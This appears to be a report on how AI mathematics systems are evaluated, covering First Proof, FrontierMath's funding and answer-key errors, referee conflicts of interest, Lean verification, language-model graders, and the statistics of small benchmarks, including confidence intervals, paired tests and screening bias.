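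Google DeepMind entered its mathematical system Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that nobody intervened while it produced its solutions. They emailed these to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid later confirmed this. At least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, then judged the solutions to each problem. The team ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models. Both offered solutions to the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four:

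| February problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Google's headline result was six problems solved, counting the better of the two solutions to each. Version A solved four and version B solved five. The team named a preferred solution to each problem and acknowledges using its own expertise to pick it. Someone without that expertise would have had two conflicting sets of proofs and no reliable way to choose between them.

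Problem 8 shows how much a verdict can depend on whom the developer asks. Three outside specialists had judged version B's proof correct before the deadline, but a mathematician inside Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. Five experts accepted the proof and two considered it incomplete. Nobody found an error, but they disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps met the team's standard for a correct answer, which was that it be publishable after minor revisions. A developer could bias such a verdict by asking only until it had a majority. Here the team kept asking when it already had three favourable opinions, and it published the split.

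The two companies also had different ideas of what counts as help. Under First Proof's guidelines, a model should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or content. The editor of the blog that published Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* wrote that OpenAI's human input was strictly against the rules. Feng and colleagues found the rules less clear. They thought asking a model to clarify a step might be acceptable if the full transcript was public, but noted that it takes an expert to know which step to ask about. They also read the rules as allowing people to pick the best of several attempts, although they thought this could be a huge advantage.

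Outsiders could not rule out that a company had used undisclosed human help, as Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* points out. From June, First Proof's organisers solved this problem by running every system themselves and appointing the referees. This stops developers from choosing which attempts to submit and from marking them, but it covers only the systems that developers are willing to enter.

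The International Mathematical Olympiad has its own experienced markers, but companies don't always use them. In 2025 the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students', as Luong and Lockhart reported. OpenAI instead had three former medallists mark its model's proofs independently and agree on the scores. Both companies' systems had exactly the score needed for gold, so losing one point would have reduced either result to silver. It is less clear who awarded the perfect scores that Xiaohongshu and Huawei announced in 2026.

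### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A program grades the answers to FrontierMath, so no human grader can be lenient. The dispute over OpenAI's role was about who could see the problems and who knew about that access.

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the questions and solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

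When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI. Its contract barred it from mentioning OpenAI publicly without permission, which it had requested but not yet received. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath, far more than earlier models. Epoch AI received permission shortly before the announcement and added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. It first explained in January 2025, after contributors and others had complained, that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

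Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. They had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to discuss the problems by email or put them in online editors. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them and did not name the company. In an online discussion, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

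Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that OpenAI employees had publicly described the set as "strongly held out". Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders can't check whether it did. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement also covers only training, so a company with the answers could still use them to choose the best-scoring version of a model, which its competitors could not do.

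Epoch AI planned a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If OpenAI's models did much worse on these than on the rest, that would suggest that access to the other solutions had helped. But OpenAI could still ask mathematicians to solve the holdout problems, or have a model write solutions to train on. A set that OpenAI had never seen would be a stronger check.

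Later results show that a model can score highly without this kind of access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did well even on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI cannot give Anthropic the problems OpenAI owns unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved four more of that tier's 41 problems than Fable 5 did. If OpenAI has similar access to the harder problems, which it also paid for, that could account for a lead of this size.

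### Problem authors as referees

First Proof asks each problem's author to suggest both referees for the machines' solutions and the single expert who checks the human proof. This is practical because authors know who works on their subject, but they may suggest colleagues who share their views. In June, the editors also used the authors' quick opinions to help decide whether a solution needed two referees or three.

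One of the June referees seems to have been Schwartz, who set Problem 2, on paper Möbius bands. UCLA's solution adapted an argument from a paper by Schwartz but cited two older papers and not that one, and one referee wrote, "it is pretty shocking that mine is not." Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that readers can work out who this referee was.

Schwartz had reason to be harsh on this solution, which used his ideas without credit, and perhaps also to be lenient, since it showed how well his method worked. The solution passed. Under First Proof's rules, a correct proof could not fail for bad citations, so a grievance was unlikely to affect the result, at least if the referee agreed that the mathematics was right.

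Authors also have a small stake in their predictions being right. Payne and Wang, who set Problem 8 in June, wrote beforehand that an advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction but only a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. Someone who has recorded such a forecast may be more inclined to see a gap in the verification.

But an author's interest in a problem can also make the marking more careful. Two AI systems gave Kolda similar solutions to her February problem without citing a source, so she tracked down the published source of their method. A referee with less interest in the problem might have only confirmed that the solutions were correct.

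### Competitors and colleagues

Rivals comment on each other's results. In its February research roundup, Anthropic (2026) praised First Proof and discussed OpenAI's claim to have solved six problems. It said that how the problems were solved mattered a lot. This was fair, and OpenAI later conceded that its process had been imperfect. But Anthropic had a reason to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's result that it would not have had with its own.

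Academic teams have similar conflicts. Jasper Dekoninck works on ProofCouncil and on MathArena, which ranks other developers' models. Terence Tao, who has criticised how companies report their successes, is part of the UCLA team. *From Solvers to Research*, the survey of AI in mathematics, discloses that nine of its authors had helped build a system it discusses.

Some contributors to the June batch worked at the same universities as the entrants. Both mathematicians who set Problem 3 are at ETH Zurich, like most of ProofCouncil's team, and the contributor of Problem 7 is at UCLA. There is no sign that any problem leaked this way. The contributors of Problem 3 considered its link to a well-known conjecture their main new idea, but ProofCouncil's answer did not include that link. It probably would have if the system had had access to their proof. All four systems solved Problem 7, so UCLA's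 harness had no advantage there.

A team with a personal connection to a problem can ask outsiders to mark the answer. Schmitt and colleagues did this when they tried ProofCouncil on open problems outside First Proof, one of which came from a member of their team. Three external experts reviewed the solution to that problem and judged the results new and the argument likely to be correct. The team member later helped these experts verify the proof in more detail.

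### First Proof's rules on money

First Proof asks for donations from companies whose systems it considers testing. By June it had received money from Anthropic and OpenAI, and funding from Google's charitable arm, Google.org, was pending. All three supported the October batch, as did the American defence research agency DARPA and two other funds. First Proof says that the donations from Anthropic and OpenAI were unrestricted and that it used them only for scientific and outreach activities. Both companies had systems in the October test.

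In June, the companies helped pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. None of their money went to the editors or directors. This division is sensible because the referees, who received company money, did not know which system had written a solution, and the editors, who did know, were not paid by the companies. The organisers also sought foundation funding to test systems from teams outside the companies.

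These rules prevent a donor from buying a favourable verdict directly, but First Proof still needs money for future batches, which could make its organisers reluctant to upset a large donor. The results published so far don't suggest such reluctance. First Proof published a low score for Anthropic's entry in October.

The June ban on contributors working or consulting for AI companies keeps a company from hiring a contributor while the problems are secret, or rewarding one soon afterwards. It does not cover having worked for a company earlier or owning shares in one, and Abouzaid and colleagues do not mention a similar ban for referees.

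### Anonymous solutions and published reports

Hiding the system's name protects well against favouritism towards a developer, a donor or a colleague's team, but much less against an author's interest. Schwartz would have recognised his own labels and terminology whichever system had used them.

The referees also knew that every solution came from a machine. A referee who thinks AI is overrated, or who is easily impressed by it, could let that attitude affect every grade. Mixing in unlabelled human proofs would show whether referees treat the two differently.

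Using two or three referees makes it less likely that one person's mistake or grudge decides the result. It helps less if the referees share a bias, which is possible when the problem's author suggested all of them. Test organizers could instead choose half of the referees from a list drawn up by someone unconnected to the author.

First Proof also publishes the referees' reports, the solutions and the systems' logs, and *Third Batch* (2026) links to them for all five October systems. Other experts can therefore challenge a verdict, and readers can see that one June referee was complaining about his own missing citation. But readers cannot learn from reports on the answers whether a funder saw the questions beforehand. If FrontierMath had published such reports, readers still would not have learned about OpenAI's access.

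### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean can check whether a proof is valid without a human referee, so the result is the same whether the developer, a rival or the problem's author runs the check. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark, counts a solution as correct only if Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking, accepts it without any forbidden assumptions. The kernel can have faults, and Lean's developers have fixed at least one that was exploitable.

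People still have to decide whether the statement in Lean matches the original problem. Leaving out one condition can make a hard problem easy, much as the missing word "shallow" changed a question in *RealMath*. A mathematician also has to judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). FrontierMath Erdős reduces the risk of a mismatch by fixing the Lean statements before any model tries them. A developer that writes both the statement and the proof has more freedom in how it states the problem.

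OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that about half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified when they came out. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, although Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

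Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. A Lean version of those proofs would have passed the check, as would a proof that a model had memorised from a funder's copy of a private test. Checking by computer therefore doesn't stop a developer from exaggerating what its model achieved, or a funder from getting early access to the test.

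### Models as graders

Language models are cheaper than referees and can read far more proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested how well they grade, using 21 solutions to First Proof's February problems, of which experts had judged ten wrong and 11 right. A model that read each proof as a whole and looked for errors caught eight of the ten wrong ones. The two it missed made false claims look rigorous, in areas of mathematics where the model was weak.

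Sun then had a model check each proof one step at a time, writing out the reasoning in more detail and supporting any outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. The model had to recheck any error it found, and it accepted a proof only when it had verified every step. This method caught all ten wrong proofs but failed to accept three of the right ones. One of those three relied on a property that specialists in the field take for granted but the model did not assume.

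Errors like these can change a score a lot. Suppose a system submits 100 proofs and 30 are right, so its true score is 30%. A grader that accepts all the right proofs and, like the simpler method, a fifth of the wrong ones would pass 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 44, for a score of 44%. Almost a third of those passes would be mistakes. A grader that accepts 8 of every 11 right proofs and no wrong ones would give the same system about 22%.

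Sun's sample is too small to give reliable error rates, and Sun both designed the stricter method and tested it. The February solutions and much of the discussion about them were also public by then, so the grading model might already have learned some of the verdicts.

A model may also grade its own work too leniently. Google's February entry gives some evidence, because a Gemini model reviewed proofs by Aletheia, which itself runs on Gemini. The reviewer rejected one proof, had two others revised and accepted ten as they were. Experts later found fault with three of the 12 that passed, including one of the revised proofs. So the reviewer was too lenient, but this does not show that it favoured Gemini's work. To test for that, Google could have given it proofs of similar quality from other companies' models and from people.

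ProofCouncil used the same model as its writer and its critic. In its June results, the critic was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, which does not fit a simple bias either.

Some automatic grading does not examine the proof. When Jiang and colleagues at UCLA ran their system Ansatz on the October problems, they had a second language model compare its results with the published answers. They say the second model compared only the statements and did not review the proofs. A system could therefore reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument and still get a good grade. First Proof uses referees to prevent this.

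People who use a model as a grader may have careers or shares to protect, even though the model does not. If developers can choose the model, the instructions and the number of attempts, they can try several graders and report the one that gives the highest scores. An independent tester could prevent this by choosing the grader before seeing any solutions and having experts re-mark a random sample of the solutions it graded.

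## How much can ten problems tell us?

First Proof sets only ten problems at a time, partly because qualified referees are scarce. In June it needed 30 experts to mark 39 solutions. Each problem also uses up a finished piece of research, sometimes months of work, and the organisers cannot set it again because they publish it with its solution. Tests in other fields also take a lot of skilled work to make. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, mention a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract.

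Tests on unseen material therefore tend to be small, and luck has a large effect on small tests.

### The margin around one score

Suppose a system has the same chance p of solving any problem drawn at random from a large pool. Its score on ten of them is an estimate of p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, gives the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the score. If the system gets k problems right, the lower limit is the p at which it would get k or more right only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the p at which it would get k or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. For 9 out of 10, the lower limit solves

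10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p = 0.555, and the upper limit solves 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.997. If testers used this method on many tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

These are the intervals for First Proof's October scores, with a common alternative, the Wilson interval, beside them:

| System | Correct | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
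|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 56% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 35% to 93% | 40% to 89% |
| MerLean | 4 | 12% to 74% | 17% to 69% |
| Siege | 3 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% |
| Humanize | 0 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |

ProofCouncil might be able to solve nearly all such problems, or only a little over half. Humanize may be able to solve some despite its score of zero, since a system that could solve a quarter of such problems would still score zero on about 6% of batches (0.75<sup>10</sup>). With 90 right out of 100, the exact interval would be much narrower, from 82% to 95%, but 100 problems would take ten batches of First Proof's current size and about 300 referees.

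Most researchers who report a margin use a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n)

for right-or-wrong questions, where s is the score and n is the number of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For ProofCouncil it gives 71% to 109%, which is impossible, and for Humanize it gives an interval of zero width, as if ten failures proved that the system could never succeed.

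Miller's formula is meant for large tests. To measure how poorly it works on small ones, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions each, using models whose true ability they had set. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true ability only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. The exact interval, by contrast, is usually wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every level of ability as equally likely. For First Proof, the choice of interval moves the limits by a few points and changes none of the conclusions.

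### Ten problems from where?

All these intervals assume that the problems are a random sample, which First Proof's are not. For the June batch, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, the organisers asked mathematicians, mostly in the United States for logistical reasons, to suggest results with short proofs. They chose ten of these for a balance of fields, locations, and perceived difficulty and novelty. Choosing for balance can make a small set more representative than a random draw would. But nobody has a list of all research problems to compare the set with, so nobody can calculate how well a system that solves nine of the ten would do on the problems a working mathematician meets.

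Where a list does exist, testers can draw from it at random. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) starts from 492 open conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, all already written in Lean. To make testing cheaper, Adamczewski drew 100 at random, and the best model settled 44% of those with a budget of $200 per attempt. The exact confidence interval, 34% to 54%, is a sound estimate of how the model would do on all 492, but it doesn't extend to mathematics in general, because most of these conjectures had probably received little attention and their importance is uncertain. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) similarly samples conjectures at random from recent papers.

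### Two systems, the same problems

The intervals for ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra overlap widely, but comparing intervals wastes information, because both systems faced the same ten problems. A problem that both solved, or that both failed, says nothing about which is better. Only the problems on which they differ count. If the systems were equally good, each of those would be like a coin toss. When all d of them favour one system, the chance of a split at least that lopsided in either direction is

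2 × (1/2)<sup>d</sup>.

This is the p-value of an exact paired test. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, which takes at least six differences, all in the same direction.

Suppose the stronger system solves every problem the weaker one does. If they score 9 and 7, they differ on two problems, which gives p = 0.5 and is little evidence that one is better. If they score 9 and 4, they differ on five, and p = 0.06. It takes a larger gap, such as 7 against 0 (p = 0.016), to pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

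Jiang and colleagues give enough of the referees' scores to work out how ProofCouncil's and GPT-6 Astra's results overlapped in October. ProofCouncil failed only the problem on geodesic boundaries, which GPT-6 Astra solved. GPT-6 Astra failed three that ProofCouncil solved, called flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax. The split is therefore 3 to 1, not 2 to 0, and p rises to 0.625. For ProofCouncil against MerLean, p is 0.06 if ProofCouncil solved all four of the problems that MerLean solved. If one of those four was geodesic boundaries, the split is 6 to 1 and p is 0.125. Overlaps don't affect the comparisons with Humanize, which solved nothing, and p is 0.016 for GPT-6 Astra against Humanize and 0.004 for ProofCouncil against Humanize.

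Five systems make ten pairs, and a search through ten comparisons will sometimes turn up a striking difference by luck. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by ten, after which only the p-value for ProofCouncil's lead over Humanize stays below 0.05. Someone who had planned in advance to make only one comparison, between the open-weight system and GPT-6 Astra, would not need the correction.

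First Proof also concluded in October that spending more on computation can significantly improve on a single query to GPT-6 Astra. The scores are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. In June, ProofCouncil passed two problems that the plain OpenAI model failed, and failed one that the plain model passed. Over June and October together, ProofCouncil alone passed five problems and the plain model alone passed two (p = 0.45). Leaving out the June problem that ProofCouncil lost to a technical fault makes it five against one (p = 0.22).

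Developers who want to know which part of a system matters have the same difficulty. Jiang and colleagues removed one component at a time from their own system, Ansatz: its structured record of accepted facts, its map of ideas to explore, its separate checker and its strategic adviser. On First Proof's June problems, the reduced versions passed eight, seven, six and six, compared with ten for the full system by the team's own criterion, which counts one partial result. These scores are not enough to rank the components. Even the largest drop, from ten to six, gives only p = 0.125, and the full system also had twice as many workers and was allowed to run longer. Jiang and colleagues say that it is not a matched control.

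A hundred questions allow finer comparisons. The mathematicians behind *Benchmarks in Leipzig* gave their 100 research-level questions to newer models in September and published how many each pair had both solved. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 79:

| Comparison | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (91) and Claude Opus 5.5 (85) | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
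| GPT-6 Astra (91) and Claude Fable 5.1 (79) | 17 | 5 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (91) and Claude Fable 5.1 (79) | 13 | 1 | 0.002 |

A lead of six questions could be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra each lead Fable 5.1 by twelve, but the evidence is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro because Fable 5.1 solved only one question that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro missed. Total scores would not show this difference, so testers should publish results for each question.

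### How many questions would be enough?

Miller gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two models, at the usual threshold, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K) / δ²

independent questions. Here ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. The terms σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² measure how erratic each model is when it answers the same question repeatedly, and K is the number of times each model answers.

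If two models' chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, then ω² is 1/12 and each σ² is 1/6. Detecting a three-point difference then takes about 3,600 questions if each model answers once, and about 1,000 if each answers ten times. More answers per question cannot reduce the number of questions below 727. Miller gives 969 for this minimum because his worked example uses 1/9 for ω², where his assumptions lead to 1/12. With only ten questions and one answer each, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect would be about 57 points. That figure is rough because the formula uses the bell curve.

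Forecasting questions are cheaper to write and mark than proofs, but forecasters can be very close together. Suppose a tester compares two forecasters by their Brier scores, which average the squared error of each forecast, and that the difference between them on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The margin on the average difference is then ±1.96 × 0.15/√n. To bring it down to 0.01 takes

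n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

questions. That fixes the width of the margin, but a true difference of exactly 0.01 would then show up as significant only about half the time. Asking for an 80% chance raises the number to about 1,770. Halving the margin always takes four times as many questions.

Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions on ForecastBench had resolved when Dominus analysed them. If the gap between the superforecasters and the market varied with the same standard deviation of 0.15, those questions would determine their adjusted score only to within about 0.04, which is about eight times the 0.005 gap between them and the leading AI system.

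The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. ForecastBench includes forecasts of the same quantity on up to eight dates, and a war or a recession can settle many questions at once. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of eight with a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.1, so the requirement rises from 860 questions to about 2,700.

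Real tests can be worse than this. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its correct margin of error, which allows for the grouping of questions by passage, was three times as wide as one that ignores the grouping. The test was therefore about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Miller's correction needs many groups to work well. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with little data, the correction still gave margins that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable ones.

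### Screening out what models can do

Confidence intervals account for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for bias in how they were selected. Testers who screen questions introduce this bias deliberately. If they drop every question that today's models solve, the score measures how often models can solve questions that earlier attempts failed, rather than questions of that kind in general.

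The direct effect was probably small in First Proof's June batch. The organisers discarded two candidate problems because of what models had found. If they had kept both and ProofCouncil had solved both, it would have scored 8 out of 12 (67%) instead of 6 out of 10 (60%). The indirect effect may be larger, because contributors knew that a standard method must not be enough to solve their problems, and presumably offered harder ones than they would have picked at random.

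Screening can also bias a comparison. The June screening used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in Momus, but not ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model in the other three systems. The batch therefore excluded any problem that Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved during screening, but could include problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have solved at once. Close relatives of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took part in the screening, so the other systems' advantage may have been slight, and it cannot explain all of Momus's poor result.

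Selecting questions that models get wrong has a subtler effect, which is that it can make the models look weaker than they are. Contributors could submit a Leipzig question only if at most three of five models got it right, and many kept revising questions that had already passed. Some of the models' failures must have been bad luck, which would not recur. When the data company Surge AI later put the final questions to three of those models 20 times each, all three did better than in their original single attempt. GPT-5.5 rose from 44% to 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15% to 20% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13% to 15%. Differences in setup between the original and later runs could also have contributed.

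No interval accounts for mistakes in the answer key, either. The Leipzig organisers removed three questions after a review by language models and later corrected four answers, three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given. They also report that Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems when it corrected the benchmark in June. On a ten-problem test, one wrong answer in the key changes the score by ten percentage points.

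### How many attempts?

The number of unsolved Leipzig questions fell from 41 to 2 between mid-May and early June, as the organisers allowed more attempts and brought in heavier models. They have since added a fourth stage:

| Date (2026) | Attempts per model | Solved by the best model | Unsolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 3 | 88 | 2 |
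| 28 September | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The last two columns can't be read as progress in the models, because the test conditions also changed. GPT-5.5 was the best model in both May stages, and much of its rise from 44 to 75 came from having twenty attempts instead of one. The tools changed as well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions in September when it could run code, but only 68 at a slightly lower effort setting without code, partly because it used up its allowance on repeated web searches. The questions had also been public since June, without their answers, so some of the newest models may have been trained on them.

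The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 20% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 15%, but Claude solved 44 of the questions at least once, compared with Gemini's 40, because it often succeeded on a question only a few times in twenty. By these figures, a user who will ask once and trust the answer should prefer Gemini, while one who can easily check answers might prefer Claude. Testers need to report both numbers and explain how the right answers were separated from the wrong ones.

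More attempts can make up for a weaker model. In September, nine configurations of newer models failed on four questions, but weaker models had solved two of those four in May with twenty attempts each.

First Proof lets each system submit one answer per problem, but a harness may make any number of attempts before it submits. In October, ProofCouncil's run cost as much as 52 runs of GPT-6 Astra alone. Nobody knows how Astra alone would do with that budget. Fifty-two attempts would probably include correct proofs of some problems Astra failed, but a person or another system would have to recognise them.

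### Is one batch as hard as the next?

First Proof's page limit for proofs rose from five in February to eight in June and twelve in October, which allows harder problems. The screening models improved between February and June, which should also have made the surviving problems harder. Referees marked on a new scale in October. The rise in the plain OpenAI model's score, from 5 in June to 7 in October, could therefore understate or overstate the progress.

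Even if the batches had been equally hard, the rise would be weak evidence of progress. The two scores come from different problems, so a paired test is impossible. Fisher's exact test, which suits two separate samples, gives p = 0.65. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang and colleagues add that comparisons between generations of models have to allow for changes in training data, prompts, tools and computing budgets. Running old and new systems on the same problems gives better evidence.

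### Getting more out of few problems

The cheapest improvement would be to include an old system in each new batch. If First Proof had also run ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the October problems, its score would have shown how hard they were compared with June's and allowed a paired comparison with GPT-6 Astra. The June run cost only $117, though referees would have had ten more solutions to read. Testers should run old models on new problems, which those models cannot have seen, rather than run new models on old problems they may have trained on. Open-weight models suit this role best, because their developers cannot withdraw them.

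The organisers could also link batches by reusing a few secret problems. If the same five appeared in both batches, their difficulty could not explain a difference in scores on them. But the organisers would have to leave those five out of the published results, and the companies whose models took the first test would already have received them.

Repeated runs remove the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in the choice of questions. The Leipzig data allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the questions in all twenty runs, never solved 25, and was inconsistent on the other 48. The published spread suggests that this inconsistency would make its score on a single run vary with a standard deviation of about three questions, which accounts for about 30% of the variance given by Miller's simple formula. If the score is meant to apply beyond these hundred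 questions, even unlimited runs would therefore narrow its margin of error by only about a sixth compared with a single run.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on a fixed set of problems, where the choice of problems matters less. They are easy to do when a program marks the answers, but harder when referees have to read proofs. Ten runs of GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $360 in October, but would have given the referees up to 100 proofs to read instead of ten.

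Partial credit gets more information from the solutions that referees already read. With pass/fail marking, a proof with one serious gap fails just as a nonsensical proof does. In June, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed exactly the same five problems, so a paired test on passes can't detect a difference between them. But the referees thought that UCLA's failed proof of Problem 8 could be repaired and that ChatGPT's could not, and the reverse for Problem 10. With finer marks, two systems can differ on all ten problems. If one gets the higher mark on nine of them, the paired test gives p = 0.02, even if both pass the same number.

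First Proof's October scale, from −1 to 1, makes this kind of analysis possible. It also makes the result depend more on the referees, who can disagree about how serious a gap is. One referee asked for a better citation in UCLA's June solution to Problem 7, another asked for a small mathematical correction, and the third asked for major revisions.

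## Can anyone repeat or check a test whose material was secret?

Anyone who doubts a score on a public benchmark can download the questions, check the answer key and run the model again. With a private problem set, outsiders can't see any mistakes and have to trust the owner. Publishing the questions would let others check them, but developers could then train later models on them.

Checking a score can mean repeating the grading, the run or the finding. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems. To repeat the grading, other experts would mark the same ten solutions. Repeating the run would mean giving the model the same problems again with the same settings. Repeating the finding that the model can solve most problems of this kind would require new unpublished problems.

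A test can allow one of these checks without the others. For example, mathematicians can mark all 372 results that OpenAI released in October, but they cannot repeat most of the runs, because OpenAI published prompts for only ten. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI summarized the model's attempts only for those ten, and only in condensed form.

### Mistakes in FrontierMath

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its mostly private set of mathematics problems, because it had found errors in 42% of the original 350. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The hardest tier had errors in 19 of its 50 problems, a rate similar to the rest.

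Earlier checks had suggested a much lower error rate. Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch AI reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) mentions known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumes an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

A small sample would have been enough to reveal the faults. If 42% of a set is faulty, a random sample of 30 problems has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including three or fewer faulty ones. So unless the early problems were much better than the later ones, the reviewers caught, at these rates, only about one in eight of the faulty problems they looked at.

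Reviewers found the errors once AI could help look for them. According to a notice of 11 May on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a full human review would follow. The final figure was higher. By then, the February 2025 version of Tiers 1–3 had been in use for more than a year, and Tier 4 for almost a year.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as about 35% before (17 of 48 unpublished problems) and 73% after (about 30 of 41). Removing seven faulty problems that the model had failed would raise its score to 17 of 41, or 41%. Solving all 12 corrected problems as well would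 raise it to 71%. The corrections could therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem, so luck or different settings probably contributed too.

The old scores made strong models look weaker than they were. If every error caused the marking program to reject the right answer, a perfect model would have scored only 58%. The actual maximum may have been somewhat higher, because a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, which may have been close to the maximum.

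The errors also affected research that used the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs of various models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that unlimited further attempts by the same models would not raise that share above 70%. As a check, it picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each one another 100 times, without success. Those failures could mean that the problems were very hard or that their answer keys were wrong.

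The owner of a private test can look for such errors without publishing anything. If several models agree on an answer that the key rejects, the key may be wrong. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found a fault in one problem's marking program in January 2026. Five model configurations had answered that problem correctly but received no credit.

Hidden errors also weaken the check on whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped its model. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in the old Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI withholds the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both come from the uncorrected version, so errors spread unevenly between the two groups could have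 created or hidden a gap.

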